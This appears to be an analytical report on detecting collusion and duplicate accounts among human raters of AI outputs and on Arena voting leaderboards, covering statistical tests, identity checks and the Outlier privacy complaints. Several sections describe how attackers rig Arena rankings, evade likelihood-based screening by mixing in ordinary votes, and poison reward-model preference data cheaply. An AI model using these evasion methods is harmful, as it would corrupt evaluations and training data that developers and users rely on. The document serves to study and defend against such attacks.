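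The researchers subtracted each product's average rating, so that two people liking the same popular product no longer counted as evidence of collusion. They then measured the cosine similarity between participants, which is 1 if two people's deviations from the average follow exactly the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. Flagging every pair above 0.85 found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people flagged were colluders. Those percentages correspond to 42 people flagged, six of them apparently innocent. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that some of the six may have copied without admitting it.

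Copying had shifted the average rating of at least half the products by 5.3% or more, and of one product by 17.9%. When the researchers counted each detected group as a single rater, the median error fell to 0.7% and the largest to 2.9%. The correction is the same whether a group is several people or one person with several accounts, so the researchers did not need to know which.

As with duplicate accounts, a larger share of accusations would be wrong if fewer raters were copying. The method falsely accused six of about 85 honest participants, or 7%. If 100 of 10,000 raters were copying and the rates stayed the same, it would flag about 95 copiers and 700 honest people. Preference labels are also harder to work with than these ratings, since a choice between two answers carries less information than a score out of ten.

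For questions with right answers, the results depend heavily on how the developer models honest mistakes. Song and colleagues applied PROCAP to a dataset in which 39 workers had judged which of two similar blue birds appeared in each of 108 photos. They tried three models of honest mistakes.

| Model of honest mistakes | Pairs flagged, out of 741 |
|---|---|
| All workers equally accurate | 446 |
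| Each worker has their own accuracy | 305 |
| Each worker has a separate error rate for each answer | 0 |

The last model also identified the birds most accurately, at 88%, so the flagged pairs were probably honest workers who tended to confuse the two species in the same way. A developer using either simpler model could have accused most of the workforce of cheating.

In another dataset, 53 workers judged whether photos contained a duck, and some photos showed similar-looking birds, such as geese or grebes. PROCAP flagged 878 of 1,310 pairs of workers when run with the most flexible model and the true share of duck photos. This many pairs suggests a common misconception rather than a conspiracy, although nobody knows whether any of the workers colluded. Allowing for the shared mistakes still raised the accuracy of the estimated answers from 61% to 91%. A developer can therefore benefit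 from discounting excess agreement without knowing its cause, but needs better evidence before dismissing anyone.

Adding questions with known answers can help to distinguish harmful groups from competent ones. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, scored each pair of workers by their matching answers minus their mismatches, as a share of the questions they had in common. They multiplied this by a factor that grows with the number n of common questions:

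2/(1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1.

The weighting factor is 0.13 when two workers have answered one question in common and 0.86 when they have answered ten, so one matching answer counts for little. The program repeatedly merged the most similar groups of workers until no remaining groups were similar enough. Ten hidden test questions then showed which groups answered badly. Testing groups takes far fewer test questions than testing individuals, which can take about 30% of all questions, according to Yuan and colleagues.

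In simulations, one attacker controlled 60 of 100 accounts. The attacker's accounts gave the same random answer to a question about 90% of the time. With two options per question, the detection method found 83% of these accounts, and 84% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker. Removing the flagged accounts raised the accuracy of the final answers from 51% to 85%. The method also caught an attack on a working platform, even though the task had only 12 workers. It found all six of the attacker's active accounts and wrongly flagged one honest worker. The six accounts shared a bank account, which confirmed the result more strongly than their answers could.

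The method looks for groups that answer badly, so one person doing honest work on five accounts would pass and be counted as five people. Yuan and colleagues' analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Bursts of activity and links between accounts

Working at the same time may also be a sign of coordination. If two people each worked one randomly chosen hour of a twelve-hour day, they would work the same hour on two or three days a month, so doing so on twenty days would be strong evidence of a connection. But if the vendor releases new tasks at nine o'clock every morning, hundreds of honest raters will start then. A developer therefore has to compare each pair with other raters who were offered the same work, not with people who work at random times.

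Synchronized behavior is a better sign of automation than of human collusion. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (Dutta and Chakraborty, 2020), a survey of the trade in likes, follows and reviews, reports that bots act in synchrony, whereas human participants act at different times and mix paid activity with their own. Raters who follow a common plan could likewise spread their votes over a week and judge honestly on all subjects outside the plan.

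Methods developed for social networks can also fail because ordinary raters behave similarly. Yuan and colleagues adapted one that links accounts when they perform the same actions. In their version, two workers perform the same action when they give the same answer to a question. On two of their three real datasets, it put all the workers in a single group.

Other methods examine who is connected to whom instead of what accounts do. SybilInfer, a program by Danezis and Mittal, estimates the probability that each account is fake. It starts many short random walks through a network of friendships, each moving from an account to one of its friends at every step. If honest people are well connected with one another but rarely befriend fake accounts, a walk that starts among honest people will usually stay there. The program looks for a region that walks seldom enter from outside.

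The method assumes that the developer knows at least one honest account and the complete network of friendships, and that the honest part of the network is so well connected that a short walk can reach any part of it. When these assumptions hold, the method limits an attack but doesn't prevent it. In a simulated network of 1,000 accounts, an attacker who already controlled 100 could add about 100 fakes undetected. Adding more exposed the whole group, including the original 100.

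Real networks fit the assumptions less well. Danezis and Mittal ran SybilInfer on about 33,000 accounts from the blogging site LiveJournal without simulating an attack, and it separated about 2,000 of them from the rest. They could not tell whether these were fake accounts or an honest community with few outside friends. *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schonebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016) describes the opposite failure on the Chinese social network Renren, where many fake accounts had few links to one another and many to honest users, so they did not form the separate region that such methods search for.

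Raters usually have no friendship network to analyze, because they judge answers alone and aren't asked whom they know or trust. A developer could instead link accounts that often agree, but this would lose the protection that friendship links are supposed to provide, which is that an honest person has to accept the request. An attacker can create links based on agreement just by copying popular choices. A vendor's record of who referred whom might be more useful, though a large family of honest workers could also form a cluster in it.

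### Checks that separate copying from innocent causes

The main objection to all of these tests is that people who share a culture, a set of guidelines or an AI assistant also agree more than their individual accuracy would predict. Guidelines are partly meant to make raters agree, so a well-trained team will look more suspicious on these tests than a careless one.

Raters may not be independent even if they use different AI assistants. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, explain that AI models used as judges can make the same mistakes because they have similar training data, designs and prompts. In one of their three-judge examples, a method that used the correct accuracy for each judge but assumed independence gave almost all the probability to one answer when the votes supported the other. Their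 method adds a number for each pair of judges that describes how strongly their votes go together. If these numbers are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the overlap. Otherwise, the best rule also depends on which judges agreed with each other.

A developer can use hidden test items to find out why raters agree. Raters who agree because they are skilled will pass, while those who copy a careless colleague will fail together. Raters who copy a capable chatbot will also pass ordinary tests, so catching them requires comparisons that the chatbot is known to get wrong. Suppose its users repeat its mistake on 80% of these items, and other raters make the same mistake on 20%. Making the mistake on eight out of ten items would then be about 4,000 times more likely for a chatbot user than for another rater. The developer would have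 to replace the items as chatbots improve and raters share the answers.

Randomizing the work can isolate other causes of agreement. If each rater sees the two answers in a random order, a script that repeats another account's clicks will choose the same answer on only about half of the items. If the developer randomly assigns each rater one of two versions of the guidelines, and raters agree much more within each group than across groups, the guidelines explain part of the agreement.

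Assigning items to raters at random makes copying harder, but it also removes evidence of copying. Suppose 20 of 10,000 raters form a group, and three randomly chosen raters judge each item. Two members of the group will judge the same item only about 12 times per million items, so they will have few chances to copy one another and the developer will have few shared items on which to catch them. Random assignment also doesn't stop a plan that needs no shared items, such as always choosing the answer that praises a certain company.

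Showing raters the same items more than once gives an upper limit on how often honest raters should agree with each other. Suppose one rater chooses A over B on some item with probability p, another does so with probability q, and every choice is made independently. The raters repeat their own choices with probabilities p² + (1 − p)² and q² + (1 − q)², and agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the two self-agreement rates exceeds their agreement with each other by (p − q)², which is never negative. So two people who decide separately should not agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average, however similar their culture or training.

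For example, if two accounts repeat 80% and 84% of their own choices, their expected agreement is at most 82%. Agreement on 95 of 100 items would be more than three standard deviations above that, and would suggest that one account was copying the other item by item. The limit is less reliable if raters remember their earlier answers, which can hide copying, or if their tastes change between the two rounds, which can make an honest pair appear to be copying. A group could also keep a list of its answers and repeat them perfectly, but that would be unusual, since people in the studies described earlier repeated between 68% and about 90% of their choices.

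One person with two accounts passes this check because the accounts should agree about as often as that person agrees with themselves. Two people who separately ask the same chatbot also pass. Test items may reveal chatbot use, but none of these checks can reliably tell one person with two accounts from two people with nearly identical tastes.

Raters who follow a common plan can also produce the same labels as raters who share a conviction. If fifty members of a religious group all prefer answers that respect their faith, they would make the same choices whether or not they had discussed it beforehand. They would also make those choices a month later, under either version of the guidelines, and with the answers in any order. Messages between them might show whether they coordinated, but a developer rarely has those.

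## How well does screening individual accounts work on public voting sites?

A site can also screen each account individually by checking whether its votes look like an ordinary visitor's. The best-documented case is the voting site Arena, because several research teams have simulated attacks using its past votes.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor can vote for one of two unnamed models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote, which makes it harder to vote for a favorite.

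Arena uses the votes to rank models, so the results apply only partly to training data. Visitors have compared popular models with each other many times on Arena, so its operators know how often visitors prefer one to another and can notice an account that votes differently. A training set rarely contains the same two answers twice, so a developer has no such baseline. The attacker's goal also differs, since poisoning a reward model requires votes for one kind of answer rather than the votes for one model that would move a ranking.

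### Arena's defenses and the incidents reported so far

Some people have a financial reason to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Mousterou (2025) notes that the betting site Polymarket was taking bets on which company would top the leaderboard at the end of January 2025.

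At the start of 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have changed it with automated votes and won bets on the result. Arena replied that its defenses would have filtered out such votes, and the claim remains unconfirmed. A better-documented incident occurred in April 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customized to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. Screening voters can't prevent this, because the votes were presumably sincere.

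Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two of them. One limits how many votes count for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's name, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena added a filter for users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", and in January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos.

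The changelog has no description of how the filter for anomalous users works or how many people it removes. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, said its method for identifying such users was public. In its current policy, Arena promises open ranking code but doesn't mention screening voters. Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade, but it limits outsiders to assessing the published tests, which may differ from the one Arena uses.

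### Scoring how unusual each vote is

Arena's founders published the first of these tests. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models. For a vote in favor of model B over model A, they calculated

p = (1 + number of earlier votes for B) / (1 + number of earlier votes).

If B won 99 of 999 earlier battles, a new vote for B has a p of 100/1,000, or 0.1. The program adds up −2 × ln(p) over a user's votes, so this vote adds 4.6 to the total. At five randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes, the program compares the total with a threshold. The random timing prevents a user from behaving well just before each check.

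The test requires strong evidence to flag a user. At the setting Chiang and colleagues call α = 0.1, the threshold after 20 votes is about 60. If every battle were as one-sided as this example, a user would have to choose the underdog 14 times out of 20 to exceed it, while someone voting at random would choose it about 10 times. The formula also gives every vote for A a p of 1, even when A is the underdog, so the test can detect surprising votes only for the other model.

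To validate the test, Chiang and colleagues picked 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 whose prompts looked normal. The test flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one of the normal ones. It therefore found only 52% of the abnormal users, and those it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. Chiang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14).

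Half of the users in this sample were abnormal. If only 100 of 10,000 users were abnormal, the test would, at the same error rates, catch 52 of them and wrongly flag 396 normal users. The false positive rate is very uncertain because the test wrongly flagged one of only 25 normal users, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. The abnormal users also seem to have been bored or careless, so the validation shows little about how well the test catches someone who is trying to avoid detection.

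### Comparing a whole voting record with an honest one

Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's staff to study a more deliberate attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The attacker identifies which model wrote each answer, then votes for a chosen model whenever it appears. Simple software could make this identification with about 95% accuracy for most models.

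Their test considers a user's whole record at once. It multiplies together the probabilities that an honest user would have cast each vote, giving a likelihood L, and calculates

T = −2 × ln(L).

A higher T means a less typical record. The program then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes as the real user. The p-value is the share of simulated users whose T is at least as high as the real user's, and the test flags anyone with a p-value below 0.01.

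Suppose a user votes in 20 battles, and in each one 80% of honest visitors prefer the favorite. An honest user chooses the underdog about four times, which gives a T of about 20. Someone voting at random chooses it about ten times, which gives a T of about 37. Only about 0.3% of honest users would choose the underdog that often, so the test flags the random voter.

Detection takes more votes when the models are closely matched. If honest visitors prefer the favorite only 60% of the time, the test needs about 130 votes to have an even chance of catching a random voter. It can't flag an account with only five such votes, because even five votes in a row for the underdog have a probability of 0.4⁵, or just over 0.01. Most Arena users cast too few votes for the test to work well. The dataset in this study contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each.

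A threshold of 0.01 also means that the test can wrongly flag up to one in a hundred honest users, or about 4,800 people in this dataset. Users with unusual preferences would be wrongly flagged more often, because the test assumes that honest users have similar preferences. Someone who asks about chemistry or writes in Persian may have good reasons to rank the models differently from the average visitor. In Arena's early data, 77% of conversations were in English.

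Huang and colleagues found in experiments that the test could identify attackers who voted at random in battles without their chosen model. But an attacker could easily avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles, because the chosen model appears so rarely that nearly all of the account's votes would then look honest.

### Publishing a slightly wrong ranking

Huang and colleagues proposed making the public ranking less useful to attackers by adding random noise to the models' scores before publishing them and keeping the accurate scores private. Honest visitors would still vote according to the answers they read, while an attacker who relied on the published ranking would repeat its errors.

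The site could then calculate how much more probable an account's votes are if the user is following the altered ranking than if the user is honest. Suppose honest visitors prefer A to B 55% of the time, but the altered scores imply that they prefer B 55% of the time. Each vote for B multiplies the odds that the user is following the altered ranking by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and each vote for A divides the odds by the same factor. If a user votes as the altered scores predict, each vote raises the natural log of the odds by 0.02 on average, so multiplying the odds by 100 takes about 230 votes on pairs like this one.

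Adding more noise to the public scores speeds up detection. If the true preference is 60% for A and the altered scores imply 60% for B, about 57 votes are enough to detect an attacker. But the public ranking then places B above A, even though A is clearly better, which would mislead people choosing a model for work as well as the attacker. Huang and colleagues measured this harm to readers as the average number of places models moved in the ranking, and found that noise large enough to help detection also changed the order significantly.

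The proposal also conflicts with Arena's promise that anyone can check the leaderboard using the published code and data. If the site gave each account its own altered ranking, as Huang and colleagues suggest, a person with many accounts could average the rankings to remove much of the noise. An attacker could also get around the altered rankings by paying people to read the answers and vote sincerely whenever the target model was absent.

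### How many votes it takes to move a model

Huang and colleagues estimated how many votes an attack would need by adding simulated votes to the historical data. Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Because the site chooses which models answer each prompt, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes, or about 66 per vote.

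Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models to find a more efficient strategy. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the chosen model's rank, for example by lowering a close rival's score. An attacker can therefore use nearly every battle. Hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank, and 20,000 votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only when the chosen model appeared. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

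Rankings can be this sensitive because neighboring models often have nearly equal scores. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers from MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing 0.003% of the ratings. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings could shift by up to five places if 10% of votes came from people who were indifferent or trying to promote a model.

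New models' scores are especially easy to change, because Arena may list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, another 100 wins would raise its score by about 32 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The same 100 wins would add less than one point for a model with 47,703 votes, as the fifth-ranked model had in Huang and colleagues' simulation. Arena also shows new models more often, so an attacker would need fewer prompts to find them.

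### Suspending accounts and filtering votes

Min and colleagues tested three defenses against these strategies. The simplest attacker votes for the chosen model when it appears and abstains otherwise, which produces long runs of identical responses. One defense discarded an account's next 200 votes after it repeated the same response 100 times. This removed about 80% of the attacker's gain, but an attacker can avoid the rule by varying the responses.

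They also tried the likelihood test from Huang and colleagues, which detected random voting and one version of the more efficient strategy. But when the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack kept more than 85% of its effect. Another version was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

To counter attackers with many accounts, Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignores who cast each vote. It discards a vote for a model if historical scores give its opponent more than a set chance of winning. With the limit at 90%, the two versions of the efficient strategy still raised the target model by ten and nine places. Lowering the limit to 70% reduced the gains to six and seven places.

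A strict filter also discards honest opinions. If 75% of visitors prefer A to B and the limit is 70%, the filter deletes every vote for B, so A appears to win every battle instead of about 75% of them. If a developer filtered training data this way, the model would be trained as if everyone agreed with the majority.

The filter is weak because an attacker can gain a lot from battles between closely matched models, where neither result looks improbable. If the site discarded those votes too, it could not rank those models against each other.

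### What an attack costs

Since no filter stops every attack, Huang and colleagues evaluated defenses by how much they raise its price. The cost is

accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + fixed cost,

where an action is a prompt or a vote, and the number of accounts is the number of actions divided by the limit per account, rounded up. The fixed cost is for preparing the software that recognizes the models, which Huang and colleagues put at no more than $440.

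Moving the fifth-ranked model to first takes 206,000 actions. If the site allows 100 per account, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts. Assuming that an account costs $1 and each action costs 0.2 cents, for example to get past a test meant to block bots, the total is

2,060 × $1 + 206,000 × $0.002 + $440 = $2,912.

The table shows how the total changes. All the prices are assumptions except the fixed cost and the $2.20 per action in the last row, which is Huang and colleagues' estimate for a site that rejects repeated prompts.

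| Actions allowed per account | Price per account | Price per action | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1 | $0.002 | 1 | $853 |
| 100 | $1 | $0.002 | 2,060 | $2,912 |
| 100 | $10 | $0.002 | 2,060 | $21,452 |
| 10 | $1 | $0.002 | 20,600 | $21,452 |
| 100 | $1 | $2.20 | 2,060 | $455,700 |

Making accounts ten times as expensive raises an attacker's cost exactly as much as making the limit ten times as strict, but the two measures affect honest people differently. Most people already have an email address or phone number, so requiring one costs them little money, though some may leave or vote differently once they are no longer anonymous. A strict limit restricts the most active voters. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the median user's level of activity, which would restrict nearly half of all honest users.

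Rejecting repeated prompts looks like the most effective measure, but the $2.20 estimate is probably too high because it assumes that an attacker must prepare the recognition software again for every new prompt. Min and colleagues tested similar software on real Arena answers to prompts that were new to it, and it identified the model in 161 of 180 cases. Arena's own filter is also milder than rejection, since it only limits how often the most common prompts count.

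Even $21,452 is a small sum for a company whose model is competing for first place. A developer can also recognize its own model's answers more easily than an outsider can, which makes the model easier to promote. The main deterrent for a developer may be the embarrassment of being caught.

### What spreading the votes does to the evidence

A daily limit is weaker than a total limit because the attacker can wait. With a limit of 100 actions per day, 69 accounts could complete the attack in 30 days, and the cost would fall to about $920. But each account would vote for the chosen model about 45 times. If honest visitors choose that model 60% of the time, 45 votes in a row for it are about ten billion times more probable from an attacker than from an honest user. Screening would easily catch these accounts if the site checked each user's votes on each model separately.

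With 2,060 accounts, each votes for the chosen model only 1.5 times on average, which roughly doubles the odds that an account belongs to the attacker. If the attacker's accounts were mixed among the 477,322 users in the dataset, the odds for each would rise from 1:232 to about 1:110. No threshold could separate these accounts from honest ones, even if the site knew which model the attacker was promoting and all the other votes imitated ordinary taste. The 3,127 votes together would be overwhelming evidence, but the site would need the tests for correlated groups described earlier to know which accounts to combine.

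Screening still forces the attacker to use more accounts. At the 60% rate, ten votes in a row for the chosen model would give a p-value of 0.006, below the threshold of 0.01. An attacker who stopped at nine votes per account would need at least 348 accounts. The defense then depends on how hard it is to obtain that many accounts, which proof of identity at login could make harder.

Someone poisoning training data may need far fewer accounts than someone attacking Arena's ranking. To submit the 200 poisoned ratings used in the MIT experiments, an attacker would need roughly 300 to 465 prompts, because models produce the intended falsehood only some of the time. At 100 prompts per account, that takes three to five accounts. A limit that seriously hinders an attack on Arena's ranking would barely hinder this attacker. There would also be no record of how thousands of other people had judged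 the same answers.

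## What do identity checks and account records add, and what do they cost?

If an attacker spreads votes thinly over many accounts, the votes alone may not reveal it, so a site or vendor has to ask for something that is harder to get in bulk than an account. In the 2002 paper that named the Sybil attack, John Douceur showed that, under any realistic conditions, one party can pose as many unless a central authority certifies identities.

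He argues that without an authority, a system can only test each identity, for example with a puzzle, and anyone with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test ten times. If participants take the test at different times, an attacker can pass it as often as they like. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because accepted fakes can vouch for more fakes. The puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs have this weakness. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that by 2010 people were solving them for as little as a dollar per thousand, and that programs now solve them too.

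A feedback vendor can act as a central authority because it chooses whom to hire, sends the payments and can demand a passport before offering any work. An open voting site has little to offer in return for a passport, so many visitors would leave. Porcelli repeats two objections to a central authority from the SybilGuard paper, which proposed an earlier defense based on social networks: no single organization has the trust of users worldwide, and demanding sensitive information scares users away. Extensive account records don't solve the problem either. Meta estimated in its annual report for 2023 that duplicate accounts made up about 10% of its monthly active users and false accounts about 4%.

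### When two accounts share a record

The table lists the main kinds of evidence from outside the ratings. The first six can link accounts to one another, while screen monitoring mostly shows how a rater works.

| Evidence | What a match connects | How people avoid it | Who may be wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Accounts on one internet connection | VPN, residential proxy, mobile data | Households, offices, universities |
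| Device fingerprint | Accounts used on one browser or device | A second device or browser | Relatives sharing a computer, owners of identical phones |
| Payment details | Accounts paid into one place | A relative's or helper's bank account | Couples with a joint account |
| Phone number | Accounts confirmed with one number | Extra SIM cards, rented numbers | Families with one phone, the next owner of a recycled number |
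| Government document | Accounts registered to one legal identity | A borrowed, rented or forged document | People with the same name and birth date |
| Face and liveness check | Accounts whose users look alike to the software | The owner takes the check, then hands over the account | Twins, and groups on whom the software makes more mistakes |
| Screen monitoring | Work sessions with the same chatbot or remote-control program | A second device beside the monitored one | People with a chatbot open for another purpose |

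A shared record can be far stronger evidence than shared opinions. Take the earlier pool of 10,000 accounts in which 500 people each own two. Suppose 250 of them are paid for both through one bank account, and 200 pairs of separate people, mostly couples, also share a bank account. A match then multiplies the odds of a single owner by about 125,000, as much as 190 shared comparisons would at the agreement rates assumed earlier. Even so, only 250 of the 450 matching pairs, or 56%, are real duplicates, because so few of all the pairs have one owner. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence because it only halves the odds.

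Network addresses produce many more false matches. For example, 300 raters behind one university address form 44,850 matching pairs, about 90 times the number of true pairs in the whole pool. A developer should therefore give an address less weight the more accounts use it. People can also hide a connection cheaply with a residential proxy, as did the seller who offered the AlgorithmWatch reporters an Outlier account. People who value privacy are also likely to be suspected. According to Porcelli, websites most often challenge visitors who share an address, above all users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

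A device fingerprint combines details such as the browser version, installed fonts and screen size. In 2010 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that 84% of about 470,000 browsers had a unique fingerprint, but his volunteers were visitors to a site about online privacy. In 2018 Alejandro Gómez-Boix and colleagues reported that only 34% of about two million fingerprints from a popular French website were unique. Neither figure is an error rate for linking accounts, because a person with two browsers has two fingerprints and an update can change a fingerprint overnight. Some devices can instead send a token certifying that they are genuine, but as Porcelli points out, this only proves that there is a device. Counting people this way would count someone with two phones twice and a family sharing one tablet only once.

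Requiring a phone number mainly raises the price per account in the attack-cost formula. An attacker pays the same for a number as anyone else, so a new number doesn't prove that a new person has signed up.

A developer can't treat matches across several records as independent evidence that two accounts belong to one person. A couple with a joint bank account usually share an internet connection and perhaps a laptop, so all three matches may result from their relationship. In such cases the vendor could ask both people to join the same video call, which one person can't easily fake and which requires no record of anyone's face.

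### Documents, faces and rented accounts

A government document comes closest to the certificate that Douceur's result requires, since a state normally tries to give each person one identity. To find duplicates, the vendor has to check that each document is genuine and also compare it with those behind its other accounts, because someone could register five accounts with the same passport. Neither step detects a rented account, because the document is genuine and belongs to the registered owner.

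Face checks are meant to close this gap. The user takes a selfie or short video, and software compares it with the photo on the document. A liveness check looks for signs that a person, not a picture, is in front of the camera. Scale AI's privacy policy allows the company and its service providers to collect selfies, ID images and recordings at signup and periodically afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

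Repeating identity checks matters because an owner can pass the first one and then hand over the account. If the owner of a rented account appears in time for 90% of later checks, the account will pass ten in a row only 35% of the time. But if honest workers fail 2% of checks because of poor light or an old phone, 18% of them will fail at least one of ten checks. The vendor would therefore lose many honest raters if it suspended people after a single failure.

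A vendor can also search for a new worker's face among all its existing workers, which is much harder. noyb, a European privacy group, estimates that Outlier has more than 900,000 workers. If the software mistakes one pair of strangers in a million for the same person, each new worker will match 0.9 strangers on average, and about 59% of new workers will match at least one. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some demographic groups than in others. Most algorithms had the highest rates for people from East and West Africa and East Asia. The software has improved since then, but a vendor with many Kenyan workers would need to measure its own error rates before accusing anyone.

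Screen monitoring is the only check in the table that can catch a rater copying from a chatbot. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports from a notice dated August 19, 2026 that Outlier captures an image of the screen about once a minute on monitored projects and sometimes records video. If a rater opens a chatbot for ten seconds per task, each visit has about a one in six chance of being captured, and the chance of at least one capture over 20 tasks is 97%. Screen monitoring can't catch a rater who uses a chatbot on a phone. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based on interviews and Reddit posts, found that workers in a range of sectors used technical tricks against monitoring.

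The images can include private messages and other browser tabs. According to its notice, Outlier deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. Under the same notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. That is a heavy penalty when one image can be ambiguous. For example, a chatbot window might be open for a worker's other job.

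### The complaints about Outlier

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual workers under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the group accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through invasive biometric checks. It filed two of the complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), no single regulator leads the case because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU.

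The complaints first allege that Outlier's pages contain up to 19 trackers, some of which send details of workers' activity to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The French complaint alleges that one tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

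The second concerns identity checks by the company Persona, which require an ID document and a video of the worker's face. The complaints allege that workers had to repeat these checks without explanation and that the checks break EU rules on biometric data. Third, four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to the complaints, received no answer.

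Scale AI rejected the allegations on October 28 as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses these tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. It also said that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data and that workers switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by November 3, when Popular AI reviewed the dispute.

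Part of the legal question is whether workers can refuse screen monitoring. Scale AI emphasizes consent in its public reply, but Popular AI points out that the company cites a different legal ground in its monitoring notice, "legitimate interests", which requires weighing a business's needs against people's rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

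The company's security argument is stronger for some of this data than for the rest. Rented accounts are a documented problem on Outlier, and repeating face checks at unpredictable times is one of the few ways to detect them. But Scale AI's privacy policy also describes sharing personal information with advertising networks for marketing, which is unrelated to counting raters. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked in the group's announcement, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" A vendor can compare devices across its own accounts without sharing data with those networks.

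### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

To count people, a site needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person, but not who that person is. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose. A trusted issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can then show a site that they have one by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

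For ratings, the most useful version would also give each person a different pseudonym on each site. The holder's software calculates the pseudonym from the site's name and a secret in the credential, and proves that it did so correctly. Pseudonyms on different sites can't be linked, but a person always gets the same one on a given site, so a second account there would be obvious. A developer buying labels could then check that two worker numbers belong to two people without relying on the vendor or learning their names.

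Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed. The identity project World runs a related system that verifies people by scanning their irises, and it reports having verified about 18 million people. Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer by December 2026. The Clear Human Web would be a part of the web that admits only programs a person vouches for.

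1. The wallet proves to an issuer that its owner has a state-issued identity.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of tokens, k, for a set period, without seeing them.
3. The browser spends one token to open a session on a site, and the site rejects any token it has already seen.

The second step uses a blind signature. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long, but a small example shows the method, keeping only remainders after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. The browser picks 5 as its token and 2 as a disguise, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets the signature 14. A site that receives 5 with this signature can check that 14³ = 2,744 has remainder 5. The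 issuer saw only 7 and 28, and a different token with a different disguise could have produced the same two numbers, so the issuer and the site can't connect their records by comparing them.

If a site accepts several issuers, one person can open no more sessions per period than the sum of those issuers' limits. This holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has just one pseudonym with each issuer. Current wallet designs don't enforce the one-pseudonym limit, because a user can delete a pseudonym and get another.

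The version that sites could deploy first would also be of little use for counting raters, because it is designed to prevent a site from recognizing that two sessions belong to the same person. If k were 100 and a site allowed 20 votes per session, one person could cast 2,000 votes and look like 100 visitors. Porcelli acknowledges that votes need the later version, which gives each person one pseudonym per site, and existing wallets can't yet produce it. With the later version, the limit on labels per subject discussed earlier would apply to people instead of accounts, and an attacker could get around the limit only by recruiting helpers.

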